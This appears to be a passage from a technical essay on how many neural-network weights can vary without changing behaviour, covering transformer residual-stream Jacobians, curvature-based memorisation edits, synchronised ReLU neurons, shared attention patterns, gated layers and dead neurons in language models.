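Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed true Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia texts. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to the residual stream before a block changes the stream after it. These Jacobians matter for counting free weights because the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix write into the stream. If some direction of the stream had no effect on later blocks for any input, the weights that write to that direction would be free.

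The results show little sign of exact null directions in the Jacobians of single blocks on single inputs. In Llama's middle blocks, the largest singular value is typically 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. In the early and late blocks, the ratio reaches about a million, so some directions there come close to being null. Most directions survive a block partly because the block adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

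The results change when Fernando and Guitchounts multiply the Jacobians of all the blocks together. The product's effective rank, an entropy rank computed from squared singular values, is 6.7 for Llama, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 for Gemma, whose stream has 2,560. For OLMo it is 326 before training and about 42 after. The figure of 326 may well be too low, because the calculation for OLMo's products keeps only the 512 largest singular values at each step, which caps the effective rank at 512.

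They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from the first block to the last. That is too strong, because effective rank measures how strong the directions are relative to each other. Suppose each of 32 blocks doubles one direction and leaves a second unchanged. After all 32, the first is 2³² (about 4.3 billion) times as strong as the second, so the effective rank is almost exactly 1. Yet a change along the second direction still reaches the end at full strength, and the weights that write to it are no less constrained than before.

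Something like this amplification seems to happen in the real models. In suitable coordinates, each block's Jacobian becomes a triangular matrix with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, and the entries above the diagonal mix some directions into others. When Fernando and Guitchounts deleted those entries from every block, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45 in Llama and from 55.5 to 314 in OLMo. Gradually restoring them increased the product's size by several orders of magnitude. The low effective rank therefore comes at least partly from strong amplification of a few directions, not only from others shrinking.

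This experiment multiplies matrices averaged over the 1,000 texts, so the rank of the product is neither a per-input rank nor a pooled rank. Multiplying averages can erase an effect present on every input. For example, if two successive steps both have derivative 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, always with matching signs, the combined derivative is 1 on every input, but the product of the averages is 0. The Jacobians also treat each token as if it were alone, so they leave out any effect a change has on later tokens through attention.

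### Using loss gradients instead of Jacobians

A language model has about 100,000 logits per token, so computing its full output Jacobian over a large dataset is expensive. The gradient of the loss is much cheaper, and training computes it anyway. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's preactivations is

g(x) = J(x)ᵀ r(x),

where r(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. If J(x)u = 0, then g(x)·u = 0 too. Every shared null direction of the Jacobians is therefore also a null direction of the gradients, and the pooled rank of the gradients can't exceed that of the Jacobians.

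The converse fails because a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared error has r(x) = 0 on every example, which makes every gradient zero however sensitive the outputs are. Even when the fit is imperfect, each gradient measures only how one combination of the outputs responds.

For a classifier or a language model, one can largely fix this by drawing the labels at random from the model's own predictions. Let q be the vector of predicted probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, r is q minus a vector that has a 1 for the label and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over random labels gives

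average of g gᵀ = Jᵀ (diag(q) − qqᵀ) J,

where diag(q) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of q. If every probability is positive, the matrix in brackets is zero only along the all-ones vector, which has no effect on the probabilities. The average of g gᵀ over the dataset therefore has an eigenvalue of zero exactly where a small change in the preactivations has no first-order effect on any predicted probability. Its rank is the pooled rank of the Jacobians, with the probabilities as outputs.

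Random labels also make the result depend less on how well the model fits its data. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, r has a squared length of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With the wrong label, it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Random labels drawn with the model's probabilities give an average of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, nine times as large as with the correct label.

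### Curvature and memorisation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) collected gradients of this kind from the MLPs of OLMo-2 7B over about 20 million tokens. They used K-FAC, which approximates the curvature for each weight matrix from two pooled matrices, one built from the incoming activations and one from the gradients at the matrix's output. The gradient matrix is the closest thing here to a pooled Jacobian measurement on a large language model. But they used it to rank weight directions by curvature, not to count the null ones, and they warn that the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable.

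Their results do show what some of the flatter directions are for. In three late layers, they kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest from two of the three MLP matrices. The model could recite nearly all of a set of memorised training passages before the deletion, but only 3.4% of them afterwards. It kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. On ordinary text, perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, a loss increase of 0.18 nats per token.

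Deleting these directions clearly affected the network, as expected, since they accounted for up to 40% of the curvature. The edit also doesn't separate the two sources of flatness, small activations and small gradients, because either one is enough to give a direction low curvature.

Merullo and colleagues' explanation of the effect on memorised text is similar to that of the ten-input example. A memorised passage depends sharply on directions that few other texts use, so the curvature in those directions is high on that passage but low on average. Averaging dilutes the contribution of these directions, as it does that of rare features in the Gram matrix of the activations. They describe the directions as ones that "largely cancel" in the average, but the terms being averaged are squares, which can't cancel.

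A similar edit to an image classifier shows why changes in accuracy are a poor test of whether weights are free. Merullo and colleagues trained the network with random labels on 10% of the images. When low-curvature directions were deleted from two of its layers, the share of those random labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Although accuracy improved, the network's outputs changed, so those weights mattered by the behavioural loss.

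### Low-rank gradients during training

Some memory-saving training methods rely on the gradient of a whole weight matrix having low rank. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, stores two running averages for every weight. *GaLore* (2024) uses less memory by projecting the gradient onto its r strongest directions and storing the averages only for the result. The method still updates the full weight matrix, and the low rank only saves memory (*Navigating LLM Valley*, 2026). For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 512, the formulas in *GaLore 2* (2025) give 6.3 million stored numbers, including the projection itself, instead of 33.6 million.

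*GaLore* also includes a proof that, under a simplified account of transformer training, the gradient of the first MLP matrix becomes low-rank over time. This is a statement about a single matrix at one training step,

M = (1/n) Σ_x g(x) f(x)ᵀ,

and M can have low rank for several reasons. The gradients g(x) may span few dimensions, which is what low-rank Jacobians would produce, but the activations f(x) may do so instead. In the ten-input example, if every input has the same activations f and r(x) = 1 throughout, M is a column of 0.1s times fᵀ. It has rank 1, although the gradients span all ten dimensions. Contributions from different inputs can also cancel. At a minimum of the training loss, M is zero whatever the Jacobians are.

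The part of the gradient that GaLore discards also seems to matter. According to *Fira* (2024), restricting the gradient to GaLore's subspace loses information and makes the trained model worse. GaLore recomputes its subspace periodically, and *GaLore 2* lists how these updates work as an open question. If the same directions had no effect on the outputs throughout training, one could drop them once without losing anything.

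### Irrelevant directions in small networks

The most direct pooled test used much smaller models. Apollo Research trained five transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to add two numbers modulo 113. It described each layer's activations using principal components, which rank directions by variance, and using its Local Interaction Basis, which also stacks the Jacobians to the next layer for all inputs and drops directions with almost no effect on that layer. The second method works backwards from the output, so it can also drop directions that affect the next layer but have almost no effect on later ones.

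The researchers then searched the interaction graphs for directions that carried variance but appeared irrelevant to later computation. Across the five seeds, they found about 14 in the middle layer among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. If 14 is the total for all five networks, as the wording suggests, each network had roughly three such principal components. In the final layer, they found many such directions among the principal components and none in the new basis.

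These networks therefore have directions that vary with the input but later layers barely use, and an analysis of activations alone would miss them. The counts are rough because the researchers judged relevance by eye, and these directions may have small effects that the graphs don't show.

Apollo Research also tested small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which had 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy. One of them still performed well with only 25 interactions between each pair of neighbouring layers. These can involve at most 25 directions in each layer of the pair, so the network needs no more than 25 directions of each layer to drive the next at that level of performance. This limit applies to the classifications, and the outputs themselves may depend on more directions.

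In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between neighbouring layers while raising the loss by less than 0.1 nats per token. This worked in both bases, and the one that used Jacobians had only a slight and noisy advantage. That advantage should have been clearer if many directions had high variance but no effect later in the network. But a direction isn't null just because most of its interactions can be removed, so the test doesn't measure how many null directions GPT-2 small has.

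## How neurons that switch on and off together free weights

When neurons switch on and off together, a change to their outgoing weights can undo a change to their incoming weights. This frees weights in two consecutive matrices, whereas linearly dependent activations and null directions of the Jacobians each free weights within a single matrix.

Take a layer of ReLU neurons with preactivations p(x) = W f(x), and let V be the matrix of outgoing weights, so that the next layer receives

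q(x) = V ReLU(p(x)).

The indicator r_i(x) is 1 if neuron i is on for input x and 0 if it is off, so ReLU(p_i(x)) = r_i(x)·p_i(x). The values of r_i over the dataset are the neuron's firing pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues call two neurons in a layer synchronised if they have the same firing pattern. If a neuron is synchronised with two others, those two are synchronised with each other, so every layer splits into synchronised blocks. A neuron with a unique pattern forms a block of one.

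All the neurons in a block S share one switch, r_S(x). Let W_S be the rows of W that feed the block and V_S the columns of V that read from it. The block then contributes

r_S(x) · V_S W_S f(x)

to q(x). On the dataset, the block is a linear layer behind a single switch, and only the product V_S W_S matters. One can therefore replace W_S by C W_S and V_S by V_S C⁻¹ for an invertible matrix C, as with the value and output matrices of an attention head. The extra condition is that the new preactivations must leave the switch where it was on every input. If they do, q(x) is exactly the same as before on the whole dataset, and so is everything computed from it.

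### Mixing two neurons

Let two neurons have incoming weights (2, −1) and (1, −1), and let the next layer compute

q₁ = 3a₁ + a₂ and q₂ = a₁ + 2a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. On the inputs (3, 1), (4, 1) and (0, 4), both neurons are on for the first two and off for the third.

Adding the second neuron's incoming weights to the first's gives the two neurons incoming weights (3, −2) and (1, −1). This addition is the mixture C = [1, 1; 0, 1]. Its inverse is [1, −1; 0, 1], so the next layer must compute q₁ = 3a₁ − 2a₂ and q₂ = a₁ + a₂.

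| Input | Preactivations before | (q₁, q₂) before | Preactivations after | (q₁, q₂) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (17, 9) | (7, 2) | (17, 9) |
| (4, 1) | (7, 3) | (24, 13) | (10, 3) | (24, 13) |
| (0, 4) | (−4, −4) | (0, 0) | (−8, −4) | (0, 0) |

Neither of the earlier mechanisms explains this freedom. The activations (5, 2) and (7, 3) are linearly independent, and when the neurons are on, the two outputs respond to every change in the preactivations.

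On the input (2, 3), the original preactivations are 1 and −1, so only the first neuron is on and the outputs are (3, 1). After the change, the preactivations are 0 and −1, and both outputs are zero. The mixture works only because no input in the dataset turns on one neuron without the other. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that an invertible matrix can be moved through a ReLU for every possible preactivation vector exactly when it reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number, so any other mixture depends on the data.

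### Which mixtures leave the switch alone

If no entry of C is negative, the firing patterns can't change. Each new preactivation is a weighted sum of the old ones. None of the coefficients is negative, and at least one is positive because an invertible matrix has no row of zeros. When the block is on, all the old preactivations are positive, so the sum is positive. When the block is off, none of them is positive, so the sum isn't either. The entries of C⁻¹ can have any sign, since the outgoing weights don't affect whether these neurons are on.

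Non-negativity is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, applying C⁻¹ restores the original weights without switching any neuron, even though C⁻¹ has an entry of −1. In general, subtracting t times neuron k's preactivation from neuron i's preserves the pattern as long as t is smaller than the ratio p_i(x)/p_k(x) on every input. For synchronised neurons this ratio is positive wherever neither preactivation is zero, so on a finite dataset some positive t always works.

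In the example, the ratios p₁/p₂ on the three inputs are 2.5, 2.33 and 1, so we can subtract t times the second neuron's weights from the first's for any t below 1. At t = 1, the first neuron's weights become (1, 0) and its preactivation on (0, 4) is zero, which still gives zero output. The ratios p₂/p₁ are 0.4, 0.43 and 1, so when we subtract t times the first neuron's weights from the second's, t must stay below 0.4. Because small changes of either sign are allowed, these are ordinary two-sided free directions.

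Both conditions come from the geometry of a neuron's incoming weights w. Each input on which the block is on requires w·f(x) > 0, and each input on which it is off requires w·f(x) ≤ 0. The weight vectors with a given firing pattern therefore form a convex cone, a fact that Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) use in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Adding vectors in the cone, or multiplying them by positive numbers, gives another vector in the cone. A vector in the cone's interior can also move a little in any direction without leaving the cone.

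### Counting the directions

For a block of three neurons, C has nine entries. If the three preactivations are linearly independent, different choices of C give different weights, so the block has nine free directions. The three diagonal entries rescale the neurons one at a time, which any ReLU network allows, and the six off-diagonal entries add directions beyond this rescaling. A block of n such neurons has n² free directions, including n(n − 1) beyond rescaling.

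The number of these directions therefore depends strongly on how the neurons are grouped. A layer of 100 neurons with independent preactivations has 100 of them if every neuron has its own firing pattern, 1,000 if the neurons form ten synchronised blocks of ten, and 10,000 if all are synchronised. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a synchronised layer as performing fewer operations, since it has fewer distinct switches.

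Each of these directions lowers the effective parameter count by one. As C varies near the identity, the weights trace out an n²-dimensional surface on which the behavioural loss is exactly zero, so higher-order terms in the loss cannot remove any of these directions. The surface is generally curved, whereas the surface produced by a linear dependence among activations is flat.

If a block's preactivations span only s dimensions, some of the n² directions are already counted as dependences among activations, and Bushnaq and colleagues count s² additional ones. The span should cover only inputs on which the block is on, because a ReLU discards the other values. Even then, s² can be too low. Suppose a block of three neurons has p₃ = p₁ + p₂ and linearly independent outgoing weight vectors. Three of the nine mixing directions come only from the dependence, which leaves six additional directions,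 whereas s² is four. In general, the additional number is s times the rank of V_S, which equals s² when that rank is s.

Bushnaq and colleagues also use this freedom to simplify a network's description by choosing C as the inverse of a square part of W_S. This turns that part into the identity and sets one connection to zero for each new free direction. In the example, C would be [1, −1; 1, −2], and the new preactivations would be x₁ and x₂. On the input (0, 4), x₂ is 4, so a ReLU neuron with these weights would wrongly switch on. This C therefore violates the condition on the switch, although according to the paper C can move through the ReLU here. The simplification still works as a change of coordinates if one keeps the original switch instead of recomputing it from the new preactivations.

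### Neurons that are always on

A neuron that is on for every input in the dataset is linear on that dataset, and all such neurons in a layer belong to the same block. If every neuron in the layer is always on, the matrices V and W act on the data only through their product VW.

With layers of width 100, W and V together have 20,000 weights (biases aside), while VW has 10,000 entries. The other 10,000 directions are free, which matches the count of 100² for a full block. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a linear step adds nothing to the effective parameter count compared with leaving the layer out. This assumes the layer is no narrower than its neighbours. If ten always-on neurons connect two layers of 100, the rank formula for linear networks gives 10 × (100 + 100 − 10) = 1,900 parameters, compared with 10,000 for a direct connection.

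Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same contrast in their linear networks. Their one-layer network has a single, non-degenerate best setting of its weights. Adding layers of the same width doesn't change which functions the network can compute, but it makes the set of best settings much more complicated.

Biases add a little more freedom, which the n² formula leaves out. When the next layer has biases, each always-on neuron has one extra free direction, because raising its bias by c raises its activation by c on every input, and the next layer's biases can cancel the change. For example, y = v(wx + b) + e has four parameters but computes a straight line, which needs only two. One of the two free directions is rescaling, and the other is changing b while adjusting e to compensate. A neuron that is sometimes off lacks this extra direction, because raising its bias raises its activation only on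 the inputs where it is on.

Engineers exploit always-on neurons when they put a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem. A solver normally needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, but not for one that is always on, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) raise the biases of neurons that are on for at least 90% of sampled inputs, when a moderate shift is enough to keep them on for every sample. They also remove neurons that are almost always off and merge near-copies. In a model of aviation fuel production with three embedded networks, these simplifications cut solving time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. Because the changes are approximate, the result shows that the networks can be made more linear with little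 effect on the solutions, but it doesn't show that the original neurons were exactly synchronised.

### When neurons can share a firing pattern

In the first layer, a neuron is on for the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. If the inputs fill the whole space, two neurons have the same firing pattern only if they share a boundary and are on for the same side of it. One neuron's incoming weights, bias and preactivation are then the same positive multiple of the other's. The block spans one dimension, and its only freedom beyond rescaling is the trade-off between the outgoing weights of near-copies. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion for networks with one hidden layer. Over the whole input space, a ReLU neuron's nonlinear contribution depends only on its boundary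 and on its outgoing weights multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector.

Synchronisation therefore adds new freedom only when there are gaps in the data. A neuron ReLU(wx + b) with a single input has its breakpoint at −b/w. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* points out that two neurons are on for the same data points when their weights w have the same sign and their breakpoints lie between the same two neighbouring data points. For example, on the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4, the neurons ReLU(x − 1.5) and ReLU(x − 2.5) are both on for 3 and 4 only. Adding the second preactivation to the first gives 2x − 4, whose breakpoint is at 2. Any combination with positive coefficients has its breakpoint between the original two. Subtracting t times the second preactivation from the first moves the first breakpoint left, and it reaches the data point at 1 when t = 1/3.

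In one dimension, n different inputs allow only 2n firing patterns, including always on and always off, so a layer with more than 2n neurons must contain some that switch on and off together. The number of possible patterns grows very fast with dimension. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci bound it using a counting theorem by Thomas Cover. By that theorem, 1,000 inputs in general position in ten dimensions allow about 5 × 10²¹ patterns for neurons without a bias. This is more than the number of neurons in any layer, so no two neurons have to share a pattern.

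How likely two neurons are to switch on and off together depends on how the data are spread. Suppose the inputs are equally common in every direction around the origin, and two neurons without biases have boundaries that meet at an angle of θ degrees. If the neurons face roughly the same way, one is on while the other is off for a fraction θ/180 of inputs. At one degree, that is about 5,600 inputs in a million. The angle must be below 0.00018 degrees for the expected number in a million to be less than one. Neurons are much more likely to switch together when the data form well-separated clusters, because a boundary that passes between two clusters can tilt considerably without crossing either.

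The inputs to deeper layers have gaps even when every possible network input counts as data. As Grigsby and colleagues note, the activations of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the next layer receives only vectors with no negative entries. Two neurons with preactivations a₁ + 2a₂ + 1 and 3a₁ + a₂ + 2 are therefore both on for every input, although neither preactivation is a multiple of the other. Two boundaries are equivalent for the network if they differ only outside the set of vectors the earlier layers can produce.

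Weight decay works against this kind of freedom. Consider a network with one hidden layer, one output and a penalty of β/2 times the sum of all squared weights. For neuron i with outgoing weight v_i, the gradient of the data loss with respect to its incoming weights w_i is v_i times a vector g_S, which depends only on the firing pattern. (The vector adds up the inputs on which the block is on, each weighted by how the loss responds to the output there.) Where the total gradient is zero,

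v_i g_S + β w_i = 0.

The incoming weight vectors of all the neurons in the block are then multiples of one vector. Because the neurons have the same pattern, the non-zero ones are positive multiples of each other. So in this setting, training that converges completely leaves only near-copies. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci prove a related result that also covers inputs exactly at a kink, as long as the neurons compared have outgoing weights of the same sign. With m outputs there are m such vectors, so the incoming weights in a block can span up to m dimensions.

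In a one-output network, synchronised neurons can also merge. If the example above had only the output q₁ = 3a₁ + a₂, a single neuron with incoming weights 3·(2, −1) + (1, −1) = (7, −4) and outgoing weight 1 would give the same outputs, 17, 24 and 0. Neurons in the same block can merge this way if their outgoing weights have the same sign, so one neuron per pattern and sign is enough. With both outputs, the block computes a linear map of rank two, so two neurons are the minimum.

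### Neurons that are nearly synchronised

Bushnaq and colleagues expect exact synchronisation to be uncommon in real networks. They therefore count neurons as approximately synchronised if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs, and define an error measure for a block,

(1/n) Σ_x Σ_{i,k∈S} (r_i(x)p_i(x) − r_i(x)p_k(x))².

They say that mixing the block's weights raises the loss in proportion to this error. But the printed formula compares the two neurons' preactivations, not their switches, so it gives 16.7 for the exactly synchronised pair in the example. The second term should presumably be r_k(x)p_i(x), neuron i's preactivation multiplied by neuron k's switch, which makes the error zero for synchronised neurons.

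The cost of a small mixture is easy to work out directly. Add t times neuron k's incoming weights to neuron i's, and subtract t times neuron i's outgoing weights from neuron k's. To first order, q(x) changes by

t · V_i · (r_i(x) − r_k(x)) · p_k(x),

where V_i is the vector of neuron i's outgoing weights. Only inputs on which the two neurons disagree contribute, and each contributes in proportion to neuron k's preactivation there.

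If we add the input (2, 3) to the example, the preactivations on it are 1 and −1, and V₁ = (3, 1). Mixing the second neuron into the first now changes the outputs on this input by −t·(3, 1). If q is the network's output, the behavioural loss over the four inputs is 10t²/4 = 2.5t². At ε = 0.0001, t can be at most about 0.006, so one input on which the neurons disagree is enough to remove this direction in practice.

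The two directions for a pair can change the outputs by very different amounts. On the input (1, 1.01), the preactivations are 0.99 and −0.01. Mixing the second neuron into the first changes the outputs by −0.01t·(3, 1), while mixing the first into the second changes them by −0.99t·(1, 2) when t is small. If one neuron's preactivation is close to zero whenever the two disagree, moving along one of the two new directions barely changes the outputs, while moving along the other changes them noticeably. A single error for the whole block doesn't show this difference.

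Near-synchronisation is a weaker requirement than near-duplication. Plate and colleagues merge two neurons only if their mean-centred activations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The neurons ReLU(x − 1.5) and ReLU(x − 2.5) are exactly synchronised on the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4, but their similarity is only 0.96. We can mix their weights freely within limits, but a search for near-duplicates would miss them.

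### Attention heads with the same attention pattern

For each position in a text, an attention head computes a set of weights over positions, called its attention pattern. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by its value matrix W_V, averages the results using the attention pattern, and multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O. The attention pattern plays the role of the switch, and the values that of the preactivations.

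If two heads in the same layer have the same attention pattern on every text in the dataset, their combined output depends on the value and output matrices only through

W_O¹W_V¹ + W_O²W_V².

Stacking the two value matrices gives one matrix with 2d_head rows, where d_head is the number of dimensions in a head. We can multiply this matrix by any invertible matrix C of size 2d_head, and the combined output matrix by C⁻¹, without changing the output. No sign condition applies, because the attention patterns come from the query and key matrices, which don't change.

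If the stacked value matrix has full rank, this gives (2d_head)² = 4d_head² free directions. Each head has d_head² of its own in any transformer, so the shared pattern adds 2d_head². In GPT-2 small, where d_head = 64, that is 8,192 directions, or about 4% of the 196,608 weights in the two heads' value and output matrices. A group of k heads with the same pattern adds k(k − 1)·d_head², which is 24,576 for three heads.

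Two heads could have the same attention pattern even if their query and key matrices are dissimilar, for instance if both always attend only to the previous token. All the new directions then remain even if the heads' value matrices are completely different.

### Smooth activations

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative preactivations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, works like ReLU here because it also has only two slopes. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that multiplies each preactivation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Bushnaq and colleagues derive their result only for piecewise linear functions, but the same reasoning shows which part of it still holds for GELU.

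For GELU, the ratio of activation to preactivation is Φ(p_i(x)), which replaces r_i(x). Because Φ is strictly increasing, two neurons have equal ratios on every input only if their preactivations are always equal too. Exactly synchronised neurons are therefore duplicates, so synchronisation adds no freedom beyond that of duplication. Even rescaling fails, because it changes the ratio. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, show that only reorderings of the neurons pass exactly through GELU or SiLU (another name for Swish).

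An approximate version holds when the preactivations are far from zero. GELU(z) and ReLU(z) differ by at most 0.17, near |z| = 0.75, and by only 0.004 at |z| = 3. With GELU in place of ReLU in the two-neuron example, the mixture changes q₁ on the input (3, 1) from 16.95 to 17.09, mainly because the second preactivation is only 2. Doubling all the incoming weights reduces the change to 0.0004. So two GELU neurons can be synchronised at a given noise scale if they are both clearly on or both clearly off on nearly every input, and the mixture keeps them that way.

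Smooth networks do have another kind of exact freedom at special weights. Theiss and colleagues classify activation functions by whether they are the sum of an even function and a linear one, as ReLU is. GELU has the same form, so GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. The six-neuron dependence built earlier from ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z therefore also holds on every input for GELU. It comes from pairs of neurons with opposite incoming weights and does not depend on firing patterns.

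### Gated layers

Many language models, including those of the LLaMA type, use MLPs in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. One set, g_i, controls a gate, and the other, u_i, computes a value. The neuron's activation is

s(g_i·f(x)) · (u_i·f(x)),

where s is a smooth function such as Swish. The gate value is a shared switch in the sense needed here. If it is the same for several neurons on every input, one can mix the value weights of those neurons by C and their outgoing weights by C⁻¹. This extension is a derivation from the formula, not a result of Bushnaq and colleagues.

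When the gate is separate from the value, the condition on C is no longer needed, because mixing the values can't change the gates. Any invertible C works, even one with negative entries. For n neurons whose values are independent, there are again n² directions, of which n are generic rescalings and n(n − 1) are new. The gates can also be proportional instead of equal, since the outgoing weights can absorb the constant factor.

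The closest published case is *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), which studies one-output networks whose gates are either on or off and don't depend on the trained weights. If two gates are on for exactly the same data points, the proof merges the two neurons by adding their weight vectors, which leaves the predictions on the data unchanged. The merged vector is never longer than the sum of the two original lengths, so merging can't raise the paper's penalty on weight size.

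Smooth gates are much less likely to be equal. If s always increases, as the sigmoid function does, two gates are equal on every input only if (g_i − g_k)·f(x) = 0 for all of them. When the layer's incoming activations are linearly independent, this requires the two gates to have identical weights, which means 4,096 exact matches in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Swish dips slightly below zero before it rises, so two different inputs to the gate can give the same value, but this is unlikely to happen on every input of a varied dataset.

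Approximate equality is the realistic case. Mixing neuron k's value weights into neuron i's, and compensating as before, changes the next layer's input by

t · V_i · (s_i(x) − s_k(x)) · (u_k·f(x)),

where s_i(x) and s_k(x) are the two gate values. This is the ReLU formula with gates instead of switches, except that it is exact for every t. If the gates differ by 0.01 on an input and neuron k's value there is 2, a full mixture with t = 1 changes the next layer's input by 0.02 times neuron i's outgoing weights.

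## How often neurons are synchronised, always off or never on together

Dead neurons, which are off on every input in the dataset, also share a firing pattern because none of them ever fires. Each one leaves far more weights free to vary than a typical synchronised neuron does. Its outgoing weights can take any value while its incoming weights move within the range that keeps it off, as in the small example from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues.

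A dead neuron between two layers of n neurons each has n incoming weights, n outgoing weights and a bias, so it frees 2n + 1 parameters. Rescaling already accounts for one of these, which leaves the 2n that Grigsby and colleagues attribute to a neuron that is always off. Linear dependence accounts for the freedom in a dead neuron's outgoing weights, and null directions account for the freedom in its incoming ones, so dead neurons are not a separate source of freedom.

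### Pairs that are never on together

Grigsby and colleagues also describe pairs of neurons in consecutive layers that are never on for the same input. Such a pair allows only the weight between them to vary without changing the network's output. When the earlier neuron is off, the weight multiplies zero, and when the later neuron is off, its preactivation has no effect. For example, if the earlier neuron's activations on three inputs are 2, 0 and 0, and the later neuron's preactivations are −3, 1 and 4, one can lower the weight without limit or raise it by up to 1.5.

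The Gram matrices of the activations and Jacobians can both fail to show this freedom. The derivative J_i(x) f_j(x) is zero on every input because at least one factor is zero there, but neither factor has to be zero on every input. Since f_j = 0 on every input that turns on the later neuron i, the pair is the simplest case of a dependence that holds only on inputs where a neuron is on.

The number of neuron pairs that never fire together depends heavily on how rarely the neurons fire and how large the dataset is. If two neurons fire independently, each on a fraction p of n inputs, they fire together on about np² of them. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 inputs, that is 250, so a pair that never fires together would be very unusual. With p = 0.001 and a million inputs, the expected number is 1, and there is a 37% chance that the two never fire together. With 100 million inputs, they almost certainly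 fire together at least once.

Grigsby and colleagues expect the boundaries of neurons in neighbouring layers to cross more often as the input and the layers widen together. If two boundaries cross, some inputs near the crossing normally turn both neurons on, so pairs that are never on together should be rarer in wide networks. Their experiments used untrained networks, and there don't seem to be any counts of these pairs in trained ones.

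In a transformer, no single weight connects an MLP neuron to a neuron in the next block, because the first writes to the residual stream and the second reads from it. Two such neurons may well fire on entirely different tokens, but there is no weight between them that could then vary freely.

### Dead neurons in language models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, computer code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In the largest model, over 70% of the neurons in some early layers never fired, but the second half of the network had no dead neurons. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, but the 350-million-parameter model had none. That model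 applies layer normalisation after each block, whereas the others apply it before.

Each MLP in OPT-66B has 36,864 neurons, and each neuron has 9,216 incoming and 9,216 outgoing weights. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, about 476 million weights are free, or 47% of the block. The earlier estimate from unused directions of the residual stream was 5.8%, but it applied to every block, while the 47% applies only to the early layers with the most dead neurons. Half of the free weights are outgoing and can change by any amount. The incoming ones can change only until the neuron fires, and a count of dead neurons doesn't measure how close each one came to firing.

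Voita and colleagues point out that some of these neurons may respond to text that was missing from the sample. If a neuron never fires on 20 million independent tokens, one can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about one token in 7 million. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so such a neuron could still have fired up to about 27,000 times during training. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true limit is looser. These neurons are dead on the sample, so their weights are free there, but this may not hold on the full training set.

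Removing the neurons is a more direct test. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) treats a neuron as unused if it never fires in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Very early in training, some unused neurons start firing again. Slightly later, being unused on one batch is strong evidence that a neuron can be removed without reducing performance. Removing the same share of neurons at random made performance collapse.

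*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) trained new models with ReLU gates, instead of the smooth gates most current language models use, to see how few active neurons a model needs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons in each MLP, and with ordinary training 911 of them were active on an average token. With a small penalty on the size of the activations, the number fell to 29, and over 30% of the neurons were dead.

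A neuron in a gated layer has three sets of weights instead of two. If the neuron is dead because its gate is always zero, its value weights and outgoing weights can change without limit, and its gate weights can change as long as the gate stays closed. In this model each set has 2,048 weights. With 30% of the neurons dead in each of 28 layers, about 290 million weights are free, nearly a fifth of the model.

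How many neurons are dead depends more on the training method than on the task. After every training step, Cetin and colleagues moved the gate weights of dead neurons a tenth of the way towards new random values, which left almost no dead neurons. An average token still activated 29 neurons, the loss went from 2.297 to 2.298, and accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks went from 46.2% to 46.6%. So two models can perform about equally well even though dead neurons leave one with hundreds of millions more free weights.

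Their definition of a dead neuron is also fairly loose. A neuron counts as dead during a training step if it doesn't fire on any of that step's tokens, of which there are just over a million. A neuron that fires on one token in 3 million would count as dead on about 70% of steps.

With SiLU, the smooth function used in models such as Llama and Qwen, all 5,632 neurons had non-zero activations. Some may still have been effectively dead, which counting exact zeros can't detect. At a preactivation of −10, SiLU gives about −0.00045, and by the estimate √ε/σ with ε = 0.0001, a weight that multiplies this value can move by about 22. At −3, SiLU gives −0.14 and the weight can move by only 0.07. A SiLU neuron without a separate value is therefore effectively dead if its preactivation is far below zero on every input, but not if it is only moderately negative.

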